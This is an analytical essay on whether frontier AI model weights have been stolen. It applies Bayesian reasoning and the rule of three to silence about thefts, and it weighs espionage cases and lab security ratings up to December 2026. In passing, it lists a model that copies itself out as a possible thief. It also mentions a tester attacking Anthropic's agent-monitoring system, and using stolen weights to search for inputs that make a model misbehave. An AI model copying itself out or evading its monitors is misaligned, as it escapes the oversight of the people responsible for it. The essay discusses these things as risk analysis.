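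The absence of a known theft is therefore slightly more likely at the weaker lab, so an outsider who doesn't know which lab is which should treat it as faint evidence of weak security. Yet when no theft is known, the chance that the weaker lab has been robbed is still about 39%, against 5% for the stronger one. A publicly known theft would mislead outsiders far more. Its probability is 5% at the stronger lab and 2% at the weaker one, so an outsider who heard of one should raise the odds that the lab is the stronger one by a factor of 2.5.

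Stephens limits his conclusion to cases where the evidence people look for is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, which rules this out. Here the hypothesis is that protection is weak and the evidence is a known theft, and the condition fails. The lab with the smaller product of s and d is more likely to have no known theft.

The reversal requires a large difference in how likely the labs' thefts are to be detected. In the example, the stronger lab is four times as hard to steal from, but a theft there is ten times as likely to become known. Warnings from cloud providers and governments would narrow the difference in detection, because they can expose a theft that a careless lab missed.

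### The rule of three

Doctors face a similar problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) were worried about surgeons who reported no deaths or serious injuries in a short series of keyhole operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983: if an event has not happened in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

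If the event has probability r in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − r)^n. The limit is the value of r that makes this chance 5%. For small r, (1 − r)^n is close to e^(−rn), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, so rn has to be about 3. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published surgical series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, and the limits ranged from four in 1,000 to 12 in 100. Since every series had zero events, the limits were higher only where there were fewer patients.

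The natural unit for weight theft is a lab-year, meaning one lab holding a closed frontier model for one year. Five labs over four years make 20 lab-years. If no thefts occurred in that time, and outsiders would have seen any that did, the upper limit is 3/20, or 15% a year for each lab. The exact limit on the yearly probability is 14%.

If outsiders would see only one event in ten, 20 lab-years provide about as much evidence as two fully observed ones. The limit becomes 3/2, or 1.5 thefts a year at each lab, which is too high to be useful because it allows about 30 thefts in the whole period. Even with 30 thefts, the public record would stay clean about 4% of the time, since each theft has a 90% chance of staying hidden.

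*Missing data as data* illustrates the same difference with burglaries. If 99% of people in a city say they have had no burglary, burglary is probably rare there, but the same answer from only 10% is much weaker evidence. Medical reviewers must make this judgement whenever a trial reports no harm, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. People who cite the lack of a known weight theft usually address number and duration, but not how thoroughly anyone looked.

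The public record is also a poor basis for estimating how often thefts happen. Drug regulators receive voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients, and these are similarly incomplete. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the regulators' guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is and recommends applying the rule of three to the clinical trials.

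### Public dumps of closed frontier weights

The 15% limit does apply to one kind of event, the public posting of a closed frontier model's weights. People would almost surely notice such a leak, so d is close to 1. The calculation also assumes that no such leak has happened, and two incidents from 2026 could cast doubt on that.

One is the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Fortune (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, guessed the model's location from information leaked earlier. They are not known to have copied or posted its weights.

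The other incident needs more care. An anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, presents the upload *numbat* as an unfinished checkpoint of Anthropic's next large model, with about 14 trillion weights in 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes. The total file size roughly fits the claimed number of weights, since 14 trillion weights at four bits each take up 7 terabytes before any overhead, but a forger could have made the same calculation. The uploader points out that the codename "numbat" appears in the Claude Code source that Anthropic accidentally released. This is weak evidence, because anyone who had read the code could have borrowed the name.

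The uploader's table of files lists only the first of the 772 parts, and one part cannot run as a model. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic has not confirmed the claim, and no one has confirmed it by comparing the files with official ones. So numbat does not meet the test for a weight leak, and the count of public dumps stays at zero. If Anthropic did confirm a complete dump, the upper limit would rise from 15% to about 24% a year.

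The numbat upload also shows why d is slightly below 1 even for dumps. People noticed it, but with no official copy to compare it with, they could dismiss a real dump as a hoax. That is unlikely for a complete, finished frontier model, because people with enough hardware could run it and see how good it was, but more likely for part of an unfinished one.

The total of 20 lab-years depends on which companies are included and on the start date. Counting only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the announcement of GPT-4 in March 2023 gives about 11 lab-years and a limit of 27%.

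The 15% figure is an upper limit on the yearly risk, not an estimate of it. At that rate, the chance of seeing no dumps in 20 lab-years would be one in 20, and the true rate could be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, an analyst who used 15% as a best guess would expect three dumps in those 20 lab-years, when there were none.

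The alternative is to start with a prior and update it, but assuming no prior knowledge does not determine which prior to use. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance, the uniform and the Jeffreys, give average yearly risks of 4.5% and 2.4% after 20 lab-years without a known theft. The paper recommends using any relevant information available. For a closed model, that would include the fact that the developer has not given copies to hundreds of applicants.

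Adding several limits together makes the estimate even more pessimistic, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also raises. Suppose an analyst calculates separate limits of 15% each for dumps by hackers, employees and business partners. These add up to 45%, but the total number of dumps was also zero, so the limit for all three together is still 15%.

None of this limits the rate of covert theft, for which the figure of 1.5 a year, or something worse, is the relevant one.

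### Thefts too recent to be known

A single value of d leaves out the effect of time. A theft from ten years ago has had far more chances to become public than one from last month. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied when people can reasonably think "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". His conditions, as explained in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013), include a source that reliably covers the subject and enough time for the news to arrive. In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg gives the example of a sports fan who has heard nothing about a trade involving the team's star player and reasonably concludes that it has not happened. Reporters cover such trades closely and the news comes out quickly, but neither is true of espionage against a single company.

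Suppose every theft eventually becomes public, the average wait is four years, and the chance of publication is the same at every moment. The chance that a theft is public after t years is then 1 − e^(−t/4). The last column assumes that only half the thefts ever become public.

| Age of the theft | Chance it is known, if all surface eventually | Chance it is known, if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | 11% |
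| 2 years | 39% | 20% |
| 4 years | 63% | 32% |
| 8 years | 86% | 43% |

A year of silence would therefore reduce a 30% belief that a model's weights were stolen a year ago only to 25%, even if such a theft were certain to come out eventually. This matters for frontier models because the most valuable weights are always recent. By the time silence about a particular model was strong evidence against a theft, its developer would probably have replaced it several times.

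The delay before a theft becomes known also raises the upper limit given by the rule of three. If thefts were equally likely at any time in the past four years, the average one would have about a 37% chance of being known by now. Twenty lab-years would then count as only a little over seven, and the limit would rise from 15% to about 41% a year. If half of all thefts never surface, the limit would be about 82%.

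The four-year average wait is invented, and the real average can't be calculated from the known cases because thefts that take very long to become public are still missing from the record. Assuming that a theft has a steady chance of becoming public probably also overstates how much recent silence counts as evidence against a theft, since detection and disclosure both take time. If no theft ever became public within its first year, the figure in the top row would be zero, whatever the average wait.

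### Independence, constant rates and false reports

The rule of three treats each lab-year as an independent trial, but shared suppliers break that assumption. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruders in the second breach came through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. The breaches also affected customers of Notion, which used Fireworks in its own product. If one supplier's failure would expose five labs together, four years without a known theft count as four observations of that risk, not 20. The upper limit on the chance of such a failure is then 75% a year.

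Skill creates another dependence, because skilled attackers are more likely both to succeed and to stay hidden. Suppose half of all attempts are clumsy, with a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance of surfacing if they succeed. The other half are expert, with a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of surfacing if they succeed. The average chance of surfacing across the two groups is 27.5%, but experts commit nine out of ten successful thefts, so the right value of d is only 9.5%. People who treat d as the chance of catching a typical attacker, rather than the chance of learning about a typical successful one, will therefore overestimate it.

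A constant rate is even harder to defend, because models have become more valuable and attackers have better tools. If the rate of public dumps had doubled every year for four years, the same absence of known dumps would be consistent with an average rate of 15% but a rate of 32% in the latest year. New kinds of intruder can also appear, such as the OpenAI models behind the July breach of Hugging Face. The company's staff were unaware of that break-in for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Years without a known dump before such systems existed are poor evidence about the current rate. Better monitoring could lower the rate, and the calculation cannot show which change has been larger.

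The formulas also assume that nobody reports a theft that did not happen. If false reports are equally common whether or not there has been a theft, they do not change how much complete silence should lower the probability of a theft, but they do make an actual report weaker evidence. Suppose the prior is 30%, a real theft has a 5% chance of surfacing, and a false report has a 5% chance of appearing either way. An unverified report would then raise the probability of a theft only to about 46%. Accepting every such report would count false reports as thefts, while dismissing them all would lower d by discarding true reports.

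## Judging whether a state would have stolen weights and kept it quiet

The formula for learning from silence requires a prior probability of theft. For covert theft by a state, that prior depends largely on motive. A state might want the weights badly enough to try to steal them, or it might find easier ways to get what it needs.

### What a state could do with stolen weights

Banerjee doubts the value of stolen weights more than many people who worry about their theft do. Weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer made it, so he expects a thief to learn little about AI research from them. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because it might repeat some of the secrets in them. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets as well.

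Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model that is not yet public. In his example, a lab has an internal model that makes its AI research five times as fast, and a lagging country steals it to speed up its own research. Neither open-weight models nor distillation could replace this theft, because outsiders cannot query a model that only the lab's staff use. The country might not get the full fivefold speedup, though, because research also needs chips for experiments.

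A state could also remove the model's trained refusals and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. Its gain would then be how much better the stolen model is than the best one it could run without the theft. Selling the weights looks less attractive. Banerjee imagines a price above $100 million but doubts the weights are worth that much, and he assumes that only countries competing to build advanced AI would buy them. Each buyer would also be another government that could reveal the theft. In his last two entries, the thieves are a model that copies itself out and activists who publish a model on principle.

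His list leaves out attacking the people who rely on the model, a motive that seems important for an intelligence service. Someone with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input affects the answer, and so search efficiently for inputs that make the model misbehave. Those inputs would also work on the original, which thousands of American organisations may be using to write code or read email. A country with equally good models of its own could still want the weights for this purpose.

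To use the weights, a state needs chips, a program that fits the architecture, and engineers to run it. The number of chips depends heavily on the purpose. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights at one byte each would take up 2 terabytes. Holding it in memory would require 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or perhaps 32 to leave room for the calculations. An agency that wanted 100 copies running day and night would need 3,200 chips, while a chatbot for a whole country might need hundreds of thousands. A shortage of chips could therefore stop a state from offering a stolen model to the public, but would be unlikely to stop its spies from using one.

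Secrecy suits most of these purposes. Banerjee points out that a state caught stealing a frontier model from the United States would harm its diplomatic relations. The labs would also tighten their security, so a thief who revealed the first theft might not manage a second, although Banerjee would not be surprised if security proved weak enough to allow many.

### Easier ways to catch up

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Banerjee doubts that frontier weights are worth much to a thief, partly because anyone can run these open models. The argument works well for tasks such as translating intercepted messages, where a model some months behind is good enough. It works less well for finding software flaws, because defenders with a better model may find and fix the same flaws first. Banerjee also compares open models with the ones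 that labs sell, but the best target may be a stronger, unreleased model.

Distillation narrows the gap further. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among developers, and send requests through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. When an American company blocks one route, automated systems switch to another.

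The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and believe it has made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper for them. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, and OpenAI and Anthropic named some of the same companies earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

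In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek was still updating its V3 model that autumn, so the accusation may be right even if the dates are wrong. The agencies also write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

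A state can also hire the people who build the models. Their knowledge helps with every later model, and they can usually change jobs legally if they take no files with them.

For a country short of chips, another stolen model may be less useful than more hardware. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China in breach of export controls, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the charges are true, someone in China wanted the hardware enough to pay for it to be smuggled.

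Finally, models become outdated quickly. RAND allows a year for a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency, and the lab may well have replaced its best model by the time it succeeds. A spy therefore gains more from lasting access to a lab's systems than from one copied file.

A state that can distil models, recruit staff and smuggle chips has less to gain from stealing weights, but it could do all three and still afford to attempt a theft. RAND's ceiling for a standard state operation is $10 million, which is about an eighth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4 and a small sum for a large intelligence service. The alternatives are a much better reason to doubt that a state would mount RAND's top-priority operation, which has a ceiling of $1 billion, at least while the target is a model that customers can already use.

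### Whether distillation suggests that nobody has the weights

A company that had Claude's weights would seem to have little reason to buy Claude subscriptions through a grey market. It could question its own copy as often as it liked, and it would avoid a defence that NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, subtly altering answers to customers who seem to be distilling the model. The agencies allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot probably did not have Fable 5's weights at the time.

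The inference is much weaker for the Chinese state. An intelligence service that had stolen a model might not give it to a private company, where hundreds of engineers could find out about it. Even a company with stolen weights might keep distilling through the API. Its copy might be of an older model, and running it would use the company's own scarce processors, while the API runs on American chips. Known distillation would also give the company a cover story if its next model resembled the stolen one.

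Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose distillation on this scale had a 95% chance of happening if nobody in China had the weights, and an 80% chance if an intelligence service had them. Someone who thought such a theft was 30% likely should then lower that estimate only to about 27% after seeing the distillation. If the question is whether the distilling company itself has the weights, the 80% might become 40%, and the estimate would fall from 30% to about 15%.

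Visible distillation is fair evidence that the companies doing it lacked the weights of the models they distilled, but it is almost no evidence about whether a state has a copy it does not share.

### Known espionage against AI companies

Spies and thieves have taken an interest in AI companies, but no publicly known case establishes that model weights were stolen. Some of these cases are also better established than others.

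| Case | Status on 6 December 2026 | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, formerly of Google | Proved: theft of trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing | Chip designs and data-centre software |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI | Charged with intercepting conversations; jury selection due on 20 January | A recording device in a meeting room |
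| Igor D'iu, a Russian national | Charged with acting as an agent of Russia and with stalking | Surveillance of a technology and defence company |
| Three people accused over AI servers | Charged with conspiring to break export controls | Hardware for China |
| Six Chinese AI companies | Alleged by three US agencies | Distillation |
| Applicants to Anthropic | Reported by the company | False identities |

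Of these cases, the OpenAI one is the closest to a frontier lab's secrets. Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked there as an engineer since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI determined that someone had installed it two days earlier. Alfozan was not authorized to use the room.

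*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the FBI's sworn statement. About six weeks before staff found the recorder, Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's AI office agent where important meetings took place. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but investigators had installed one by 5 October, and it filmed him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him four days later. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any file on the memory card, so at that stage nobody knew whether the recorder had captured a conversation.

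Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC. Prosecutors said many of them contain discussions of possible trade secrets. If the dates are right, a device installed on 28 September cannot account for the earlier recordings, and OpenAI would have found one recorder within two days but missed several weeks of eavesdropping.

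Any link between the OpenAI engineer and a foreign government is only an allegation so far. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family when a judge ordered him held without bail. A court filing alleges that the royal was recruiting him for a Saudi AI project and wrote to him in May that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Recruiting an engineer is not a crime, and the messages could fit an ordinary job offer.

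The only charge is one count under the federal Wiretap Act, which carries up to five years in prison. On 24 November the same judge, Alex Tse, allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Tse remarked that the case involved "no spy story" at that point, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan's lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. Even if they prove everything they allege, a microphone in a meeting room does not copy weights, though it might reveal who has access to them.

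The Russian case is less directly about AI. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) describes an alleged scheme to watch and gather information on a Silicon Valley company. Constantin identifies the company as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software.

In a filing before it went public, Anthropic said it expected applicants with false identities to keep coming, and that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. The filing is good evidence of attempts, since a company has little reason to invent such a risk. But a false identity does not reveal the applicant's motive, and many North Korean IT workers who use one mainly want the salary.

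A state that stole model weights would probably have good reason to keep the theft quiet. It could run the model on its own hardware without releasing it, and disclosure could lead the developer to close off the access the state had used. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats highly capable states as the most difficult attackers to defend against, so a developer might also fail to detect the theft. The absence of a public leak is therefore weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model's weights, though it is not evidence that one has.

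### How long state thefts have stayed hidden

The Soviet theft of American atomic secrets is the best-documented example of how long a state's espionage can stay hidden. Several people passed information to Moscow from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The public learned about some of them within a few years, and about others only after half a century or more.

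| Spy | Active in the project | Authorities identified him | Public learned of him | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | 1943–46 | 1949 | 1950 | Confession and arrest |
| Theodore Hall | 1944–46 | 1950 | 1995–96 | Release of decoded Soviet telegrams |
| George Koval | 1944–46 | 1950s | 2007 | A posthumous Russian medal |
| Oscar Seborer | 1944–46 | 1950s | 2019 | Historians working from released FBI files |

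American codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall through a project called Venona. Soviet officials encrypted their telegrams with pages of random numbers, a method that nobody can break if the sender uses each page only once. In 1942 the Soviets duplicated some of the pages, and the codebreakers exploited the mistake. They eventually read about half of the 1944 telegrams between Soviet intelligence in New York and Moscow, but less than 2% of those from 1945. A spy's chance of being identified therefore depended heavily on the year his handlers wrote about him. Historians counted 349 people in the United States who appear in the telegrams as secret contacts of Soviet intelligence, but could match fewer than half to real names.

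Hall's case also shows how long a government can keep a discovery secret. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him, partly because a trial might have exposed Venona. The US government kept Venona from the American public until July 1995, even though Soviet intelligence already knew about it from its own agents. An agency that learned today from an informant or an intercepted message that a model had been stolen would have a similar reason to say nothing.

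In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in the company's software updates and went unnoticed for about 14 months. FireEye's staff began to uncover the attack after they noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. The attackers had removed their code from SolarWinds' own systems about six months earlier. If they had broken into FireEye without registering that phone, the attack might have been discovered much later.

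A third case is the theft of about 22 million people's records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which American officials attributed to China. The attackers took background-check files in the summer of 2014, and the agency discovered the intrusion the following April. The files included answers about debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which a foreign intelligence service could use to pressure people, possibly including some who now work at AI companies.

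We know about all these operations only because a duplicated page, an unfamiliar phone or a medal ceremony exposed them. They show that a state can keep a theft secret for months or decades, but not how often states do, because the thefts that never came to light are missing from the record. A state that stole model weights would not need decades of secrecy, since a year or two would let it use the model while it was most valuable.

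### Whether a theft has probably already happened

Some prominent people have made similar claims. The investor Marc Andreessen called American AI labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and argued that secrets could easily pass to Beijing, according to Fortune (2024). *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes Ding's theft from Google as "probably just the tip of the iceberg".

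Neither remark specifically claims that a state has the weights of a frontier model. Andreessen described what could happen, and Aschenbrenner was generalising from a theft of code. TokenFeed's *China May Have Read Anthropic's Homework* is more specific. It retells a report by the news site Semafor that the White House feared a China-linked group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House has not confirmed this, and a group could have access to the model without having its weights.

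The case for believing that a theft has happened is stronger than these remarks suggest, because it does not depend on a leaked document or a named thief. Frontier models are among the most valuable files in the world. Several states have the skill to try to steal them, and the leading ones can run more than 100 standard operations a year. The weights exist in many copies, some of them on partners' machines. States have stolen well-guarded secrets before, and outsiders probably could not tell a successful theft from no theft. Someone who accepts all this can conclude that a theft has probably happened somewhere, even if the chance of success in any one year is small.

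To calculate how small, suppose there are four states and four labs, and each state has the same independent chance every year of stealing each lab's best model. Over three years, there are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 opportunities.

| Chance of theft per opportunity | Chance of at least one theft in 48 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21% |
| 1% | 38% |
| 1.4% | 49% |
| 3% | 77% |

Under these assumptions, "probably" means a chance of just over 1.4% per state, lab and year. That sounds low, which helps explain why people who know intelligence agencies well find the claim easy to believe.

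These results depend heavily on the assumption that the opportunities are independent, however. The labs may use similar defences, so a state that could steal from one could steal from them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that these defences stop every state and a 50% chance that they leave the 3% risk in the last row. The average risk per opportunity is then 1.5%, which would give a 52% chance of at least one theft if the opportunities were independent. The actual chance is half of 77%, or about 38%.

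Sceptics also have a better argument than that of the lab official who trusted the lack of similar Chinese models. American officials have publicly accused foreigners or their suspected helpers of distilling models, smuggling servers, watching a company's staff and bugging a meeting room. A Chinese theft of frontier weights would be a stronger argument for export controls and for guarding the labs than any of these, and many officials would like to make it. Yet nobody in government has publicly alleged one. People who think a theft has probably happened have not produced an example involving weights, despite having had years to do so. Their argument also relies entirely on guessed probabilities, and a guess of 0.5% is on its face as reasonable as a guess of 3%.

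Officials' silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the accusations they have made exposed no secret source. Companies can see distillation in their own customer records, and OpenAI's staff found the recorder themselves. Officials would probably learn of a stolen model inside a foreign intelligence service through a spy or an intercept, as they learned of Hall. The lack of an official accusation should therefore lower the probability of a theft that a lab would have detected, but it should do so much less for a theft that only an intelligence agency could know about.

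The sceptics are right that nobody should report a theft of frontier weights as fact, but that doesn't mean one is unlikely. Judging whether a theft has probably happened requires an estimate of how often a capable state would succeed against these labs, which can't be derived from a list of known spies.

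## Evidence about protection that does not depend on a theft becoming public

How often a capable state would succeed in stealing a frontier lab's weights depends on the lab's defences, and outsiders can learn something about those defences without waiting for a theft to become public. The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how few assumptions outsiders must make to infer from each how well the weights are protected.

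| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by people with internal access | Whether the defences work when somebody attacks them | The company chooses what the testers may attack, for how long, and what to publish |
| A company's own admissions | Gaps that its staff know about | Staff may not know the worst gaps, and vague wording can hide how large a gap is |
| Ratings by outsiders | How a lab's known practices compare with a standard | Outsiders can miss secret defences and secret flaws |
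| Break-ins near the weights | One route that really worked | The intruders may have reached systems that share little with weight storage |
| Attacks on other industries | What attackers can do to well-defended targets | The other targets hold different things and defend them differently |

Direct evidence can still be poor, so a careless test from inside a lab may be less informative than a careful rating from outside.

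### Tests from inside a lab

In an ideal test, a skilled team tries to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights out of the lab's network. The lab learns whether its controls stop the transfer and whether anyone notices it, even if no one has ever tried to steal the real weights. No leading lab is known to have published a full account of such a test.

The nearest published example is a test of a different system, the software with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. A staff member of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking it in early 2026. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a company document. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that none was as severe as the weaknesses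 Anthropic already knew about. This isn't reassuring, because it means the company was running the system with worse flaws than the tester found.

The METR exercise also shows how small such tests can be. It used one capable person working for several weeks, which is roughly the attacker that RAND's SL2 is meant to stop. Even if the tester had found nothing, that would have been little evidence of protection against ten professionals working for months, let alone a state. An inside tester does have a head start, however, because the company can explain how its systems fit together, which a thief would have to work out.

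Anthropic has commissioned or carried out some checks of its weight security too. Its report on the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it introduced in May 2025 had a section on audits. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3. An audit normally checks whether a company follows its standard, so a lab can pass and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service if the standard leaves out such services.

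### Which attackers Anthropic leaves out

In an appendix to its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic gives the clearest public admission by any leading lab of the limits of its weight security. According to rud.is's summary, the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic explicitly puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-day flaws out of scope, and says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them.

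Anthropic does not promise to stop the attackers it calls "out of scope", but those attackers could still fail. Neither the in-scope nor the out-of-scope list covers a state group that uses only stolen passwords and known flaws, and defences built for criminals might well stop such a group.

The exclusion of insiders is more surprising than the exclusion of states, because RAND calls for protection against insiders at SL3 but against states only from SL4. A lab that doesn't claim to protect against its most capable insiders probably does not fully meet SL3, though much depends on what "sophisticated" means.

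Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to the weights, a rule that only approved programs can run, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. These are serious measures, and several resemble RAND's recommendations. But Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten without identifying which six, so any given control is more likely than not to have a weakness that outsiders cannot read about. The redactions are reasonable because publishing weaknesses would help thieves, but they make the list much less informative.

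The same appendix covers a model that an intelligence service would especially want. Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which was its most capable model outside the company at the time. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, so rivals cannot distil it. thezvi thinks theft of the model would be extremely bad and objects that the company still protects its weights only to ASL-3.

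Anthropic's admission that a foreign state could steal from it is credible because companies rarely volunteer this, especially in the months before they sell shares to the public. The admission still served Anthropic's interests. Saying that no developer meets the standard makes Anthropic's own shortfall look normal, and Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' defences. Having published a warning may also help Anthropic if it later has to explain a theft to investors.

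A company can disclose only the gaps it has found. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran contractors' conversations with its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. The episode shows that a safeguard can be off for eleven months while the company believes it is on. Although these filters are unrelated to weight storage, any of the ten controls on weights could fail in the same way. In an April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, a model it was giving only to selected partners, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its processes, including those for security. It judged them tolerable at the time but "insufficient for more capable future models".

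Other developers' published frameworks mostly describe the protection they aim for. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 requires security that can stop a "motivated non-state actor", so it leaves out states, much as Anthropic does. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same month uses RAND's scale and recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls for models that reach its "High" capability level. Recommending SL4 does not disclose which level a company has reached, and none of these documents is an admission comparable to Anthropic's.

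Hiring is another weak sign of what a lab thinks it lacks. According to Constantin, OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and RAND's list for SL4 includes security staff with intelligence agency experience. The recruitment suggests OpenAI takes state espionage seriously, but new staff need time and authority to change anything.

### The ratings reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the source for the ratings as two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news account, gives the same rating.

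The difference between a lab at SL3 and one just below it is larger than it seems, because the first would probably stop a cybercrime syndicate or a dishonest employee, while the second has some gap that one of them might find. The published accounts do not identify that gap. Under either rating, both companies fall short of SL4, which would protect against states.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3, which she called "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports her view that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. These measures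 could slow the development of new models. She also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments with the labs.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, saw a mismatch between the labs' warnings about AI and their spending on cybersecurity. She said they could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Her criticism is more about the labs' effort than their results. A lab could spend too little by her standard and still be hard to steal from, though the ratings give no reason to think so.

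Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the rating. An outsider may rate the company too low because it keeps a hardware limit on outgoing data secret, or too high because a published rule that two people must approve access to the weights was never applied to an old backup.

The objection does little to support the larger claim that Anthropic is safe from states. In its August report, Anthropic itself had said that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough and that it was investing heavily to improve. RAND and Anthropic therefore disagree mainly about how Anthropic compares with SL3. OpenAI has made no equally explicit public admission to compare with the rating, so the reviews matter more in its case, as does the doubt about how RAND reached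 its conclusions.

This evidence could easily be counted several times, because some of the people cited may be relying on the same assessment. The two unnamed sources may have described the same reviews, and Rosen's view may rest on some of the same information. RAND also wrote the SL scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the opinion essay that criticised Anthropic's basic security, had already put frontier companies at roughly SL3 earlier in the year. Anthropic's admission comes closest to independent confirmation, because its staff know the company's systems without relying on RAND.

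The ratings are mildly reassuring about other attackers. Assessors put both labs close to SL3, which is some evidence against the fear that any competent criminal could steal a frontier model.

### Break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI

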